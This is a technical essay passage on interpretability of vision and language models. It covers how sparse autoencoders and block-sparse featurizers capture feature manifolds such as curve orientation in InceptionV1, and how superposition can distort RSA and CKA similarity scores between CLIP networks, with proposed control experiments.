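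Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* tested SAEs of five designs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The SAEs needed far more features than the manifolds had dimensions, a pattern called dilution. For temperature, for example, one feature fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore define superposition by counting dimensions instead of features. If manifold $i$ lies in a space of $k_i$ dimensions, a layer of width $d$ is in superposition when $\sum_i k_i > d$. In the circle example, orientation contributes 2 to this sum whether the SAE uses 4 features or 16.

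Ivanov and colleagues make a related distinction between two reasons features may share dimensions. Unrelated features may share them because they rarely occur together, and an SAE should undo this kind of compression. With related features, the reason may be that their arrangement is meaningful. In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails are opposite directions on a line. These five features occupy three dimensions, but separating rock, paper and scissors into unrelated features would lose the relationship between them.

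Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, applied this idea to InceptionV1. Their block-sparse featurizer replaces single directions with blocks of $b$ directions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

$D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ contains its $b$ coordinates, and $S$ is the set of $k$ blocks with the largest coordinate vectors. The coordinates can be negative, so an active block can describe any point in the space its directions span. On artificial data made of known manifolds, these blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE.

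In InceptionV1, one block with 16 dimensions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues separated its response into harmonics, which repeat once, twice or more often in a full turn. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Fel and colleagues argue that both the curve detector neurons and Gorton's features are fragments of this single manifold.

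This suggests another interpretation of neuron 359. The second harmonic has the same value for curves 180 degrees apart, and Fel and colleagues use it to explain a family of curve neurons whose responses repeat every 180 degrees. They don't name neuron 359, but if its two preferred orientations are 180 degrees apart, it may mainly follow the second harmonic. The double curve would then be one coordinate of a larger family, rather than a mixture to undo or a separate object.

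However, the harmonics don't show that the manifold is more fundamental than the detectors. The activations of ten evenly spaced curve detectors with similar tuning would also trace a closed loop as the curve turns, and decomposing that loop would give harmonics. The ten detectors would fit inside a block of 16 dimensions. The block gives a more compact description of the family, but to choose between the two accounts, we would need to know how mixed4a uses the activations.

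Fel and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions typical concepts need in DINOv3. They used the stable rank, which divides a block's total variance by the variance along its strongest direction. The average stayed between two and four, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. But the stable rank can understate the number of dimensions in use. For example, if each of the three curve harmonics filled its own plane evenly, together they would need six dimensions but have a stable rank of only about 3.4.

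These estimates can't establish superposition either. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, averages over 32,000 blocks. At three dimensions each, the blocks total 96,000 dimensions, far more than the model's width of 768. But the researchers chose the number of blocks, just as they choose the number of features in an SAE.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds may also explain why SAEs find different features when retrained, since different sets of directions can cover the same manifold equally well. This can't be the whole explanation for CLIP, where half of the features had no match above 0.5 in a second dictionary. If two dictionaries each cover a circle with eight evenly spaced directions, every direction has a match of at least 0.92, whatever the rotation between the two sets. Even with four directions, the worst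 match is 0.71. The explanation may work better for surfaces with more dimensions, where two dictionaries can differ more.

### Structure that comes from the images

An SAE might also find sensible features in a network that has learned nothing, because photographs themselves have sparse structure. Suppose a small region of an image is a sum of a few patterns $b_j$, such as edges, with strengths $s_j$. A layer with random weights $A$ turns it into

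$$Ax = \sum_j s_j\,(A b_j)$$

The strengths are as sparse as before, and each pattern now has its own direction $Ab_j$. An SAE could recover those directions and find features that respond to edges, although the network was never trained to detect edges. A ReLU after the random weights complicates this but doesn't remove all the structure. If there are more patterns than channels, the patterns are even in superposition by the usual definition.

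The objection is strongest for early layers, since Olshausen and Field obtained edge-like patterns from image pixels alone. It is weaker for Fry's features for France or the 1950s, because random weights are unlikely to group photographs that look so different. For curves, the strength of the objection is somewhere in between.

The control would be to reset the network's weights at random, train an SAE with the same settings on the same images, and run the same interpretability tests. Neither Gorton nor Fry reports this control. For InceptionV1, repeating the tuning test on curves would show how much of the neat arrangement of curve features depends on training.

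### Similarity between networks in superposition

Superposition would also affect comparisons between architectures. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) model a layer's activations as $y = Az$, where $z$ contains the strengths of $n$ features and the matrix $A$ compresses them into $m$ dimensions. They show that two networks with identical features can look very different.

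Two common measures of similarity are representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both compare how similar each network finds every pair of images. For features with zero mean, equal variance and no correlations, Liu and colleagues prove that RSA and the linear version of CKA both approach

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,h_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} h_{ij}^2}}$$

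where $g_{ij}$ is the dot product between the directions of features $i$ and $j$ in one network, $a$, and $h_{ij}$ is the same dot product in the other, $b$. The result therefore depends on how each network arranges its features, even when both networks have the same ones.

For example, let network $a$ represent three features as (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and let network $b$ represent the same features as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If only one feature is active at a time and its strength is never negative, both networks represent exactly which feature is active and how strongly. But the formula gives a similarity of 0.6 instead of 1, because the first feature points opposite to the second in $a$ and opposite to the third in $b$.

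For random, independent arrangements with the same width, the expected similarity is roughly $m/(m+n)$. Extending the derivation to different widths gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_a m_b}{(m_a+n)(m_b+n)}}$$

Suppose CLIP's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 both represented the same 10,000 features, with the widths proposed for the matched comparison:

| Networks compared | Widths | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
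| Two ResNet-50s | 2,048 and 2,048 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 | 2,048 and 768 | 0.11 |
| Two ViT-B/32s | 768 and 768 | 0.07 |

All the pairs would have identical features and differ only in the amount of compression, but a researcher could conclude that convolutional networks agree with each other more than transformers do. Real networks probably arrange features less independently than this, especially when they share a training task, so their scores should be higher.

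In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that two networks that share only some features can score higher than two networks that have identical features but compress them more. By the same calculation, two networks of width 768 with 1,000 features each, half of them shared, would score about 0.22, three times the score of the two ViTs with 10,000 identical features.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose comparing recovered features instead of raw activations. The matched-feature score described for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 does this, but it depends on the SAEs recovering the right features. In principle, features can be recovered if they are sparse enough. Liu and colleagues put the boundary at about $m = k\ln(n/k)$, where $k$ is the number of features active at once.

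If CLIP ViT-B/32 had 49,152 features and an L0 of 64, it would need about 425 dimensions to guarantee that the features could be recovered from its activations, and it has 768. The L1 dictionaries for patch tokens have an L0 of 300 to 700, which would require about 1,500 to 3,000 dimensions. If those dictionaries described CLIP correctly, recovery would not be guaranteed.

Liu and colleagues tested their remedy on CLS tokens from DINO and CLIP. They used linear maps to predict one network's activations from either the other network's raw activations or its SAE features. The SAE features gave better predictions for most of the pairs and layers tested, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of superposition.

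That result could have a simpler explanation. The two SAEs were trained together, so that each network's features had to reconstruct both networks' activations. The dictionaries also had twice as many features as the activations had dimensions, and selecting the top $k$ features is a nonlinear step. A nonlinear code trained to predict the other network could outperform the raw activations even without superposition.

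A stronger test would be to train the SAEs separately and compare them with a nonlinear code of the same size that isn't sparse. Including CLIP's ResNets would show whether the effect also occurs between a convolutional network and a transformer.
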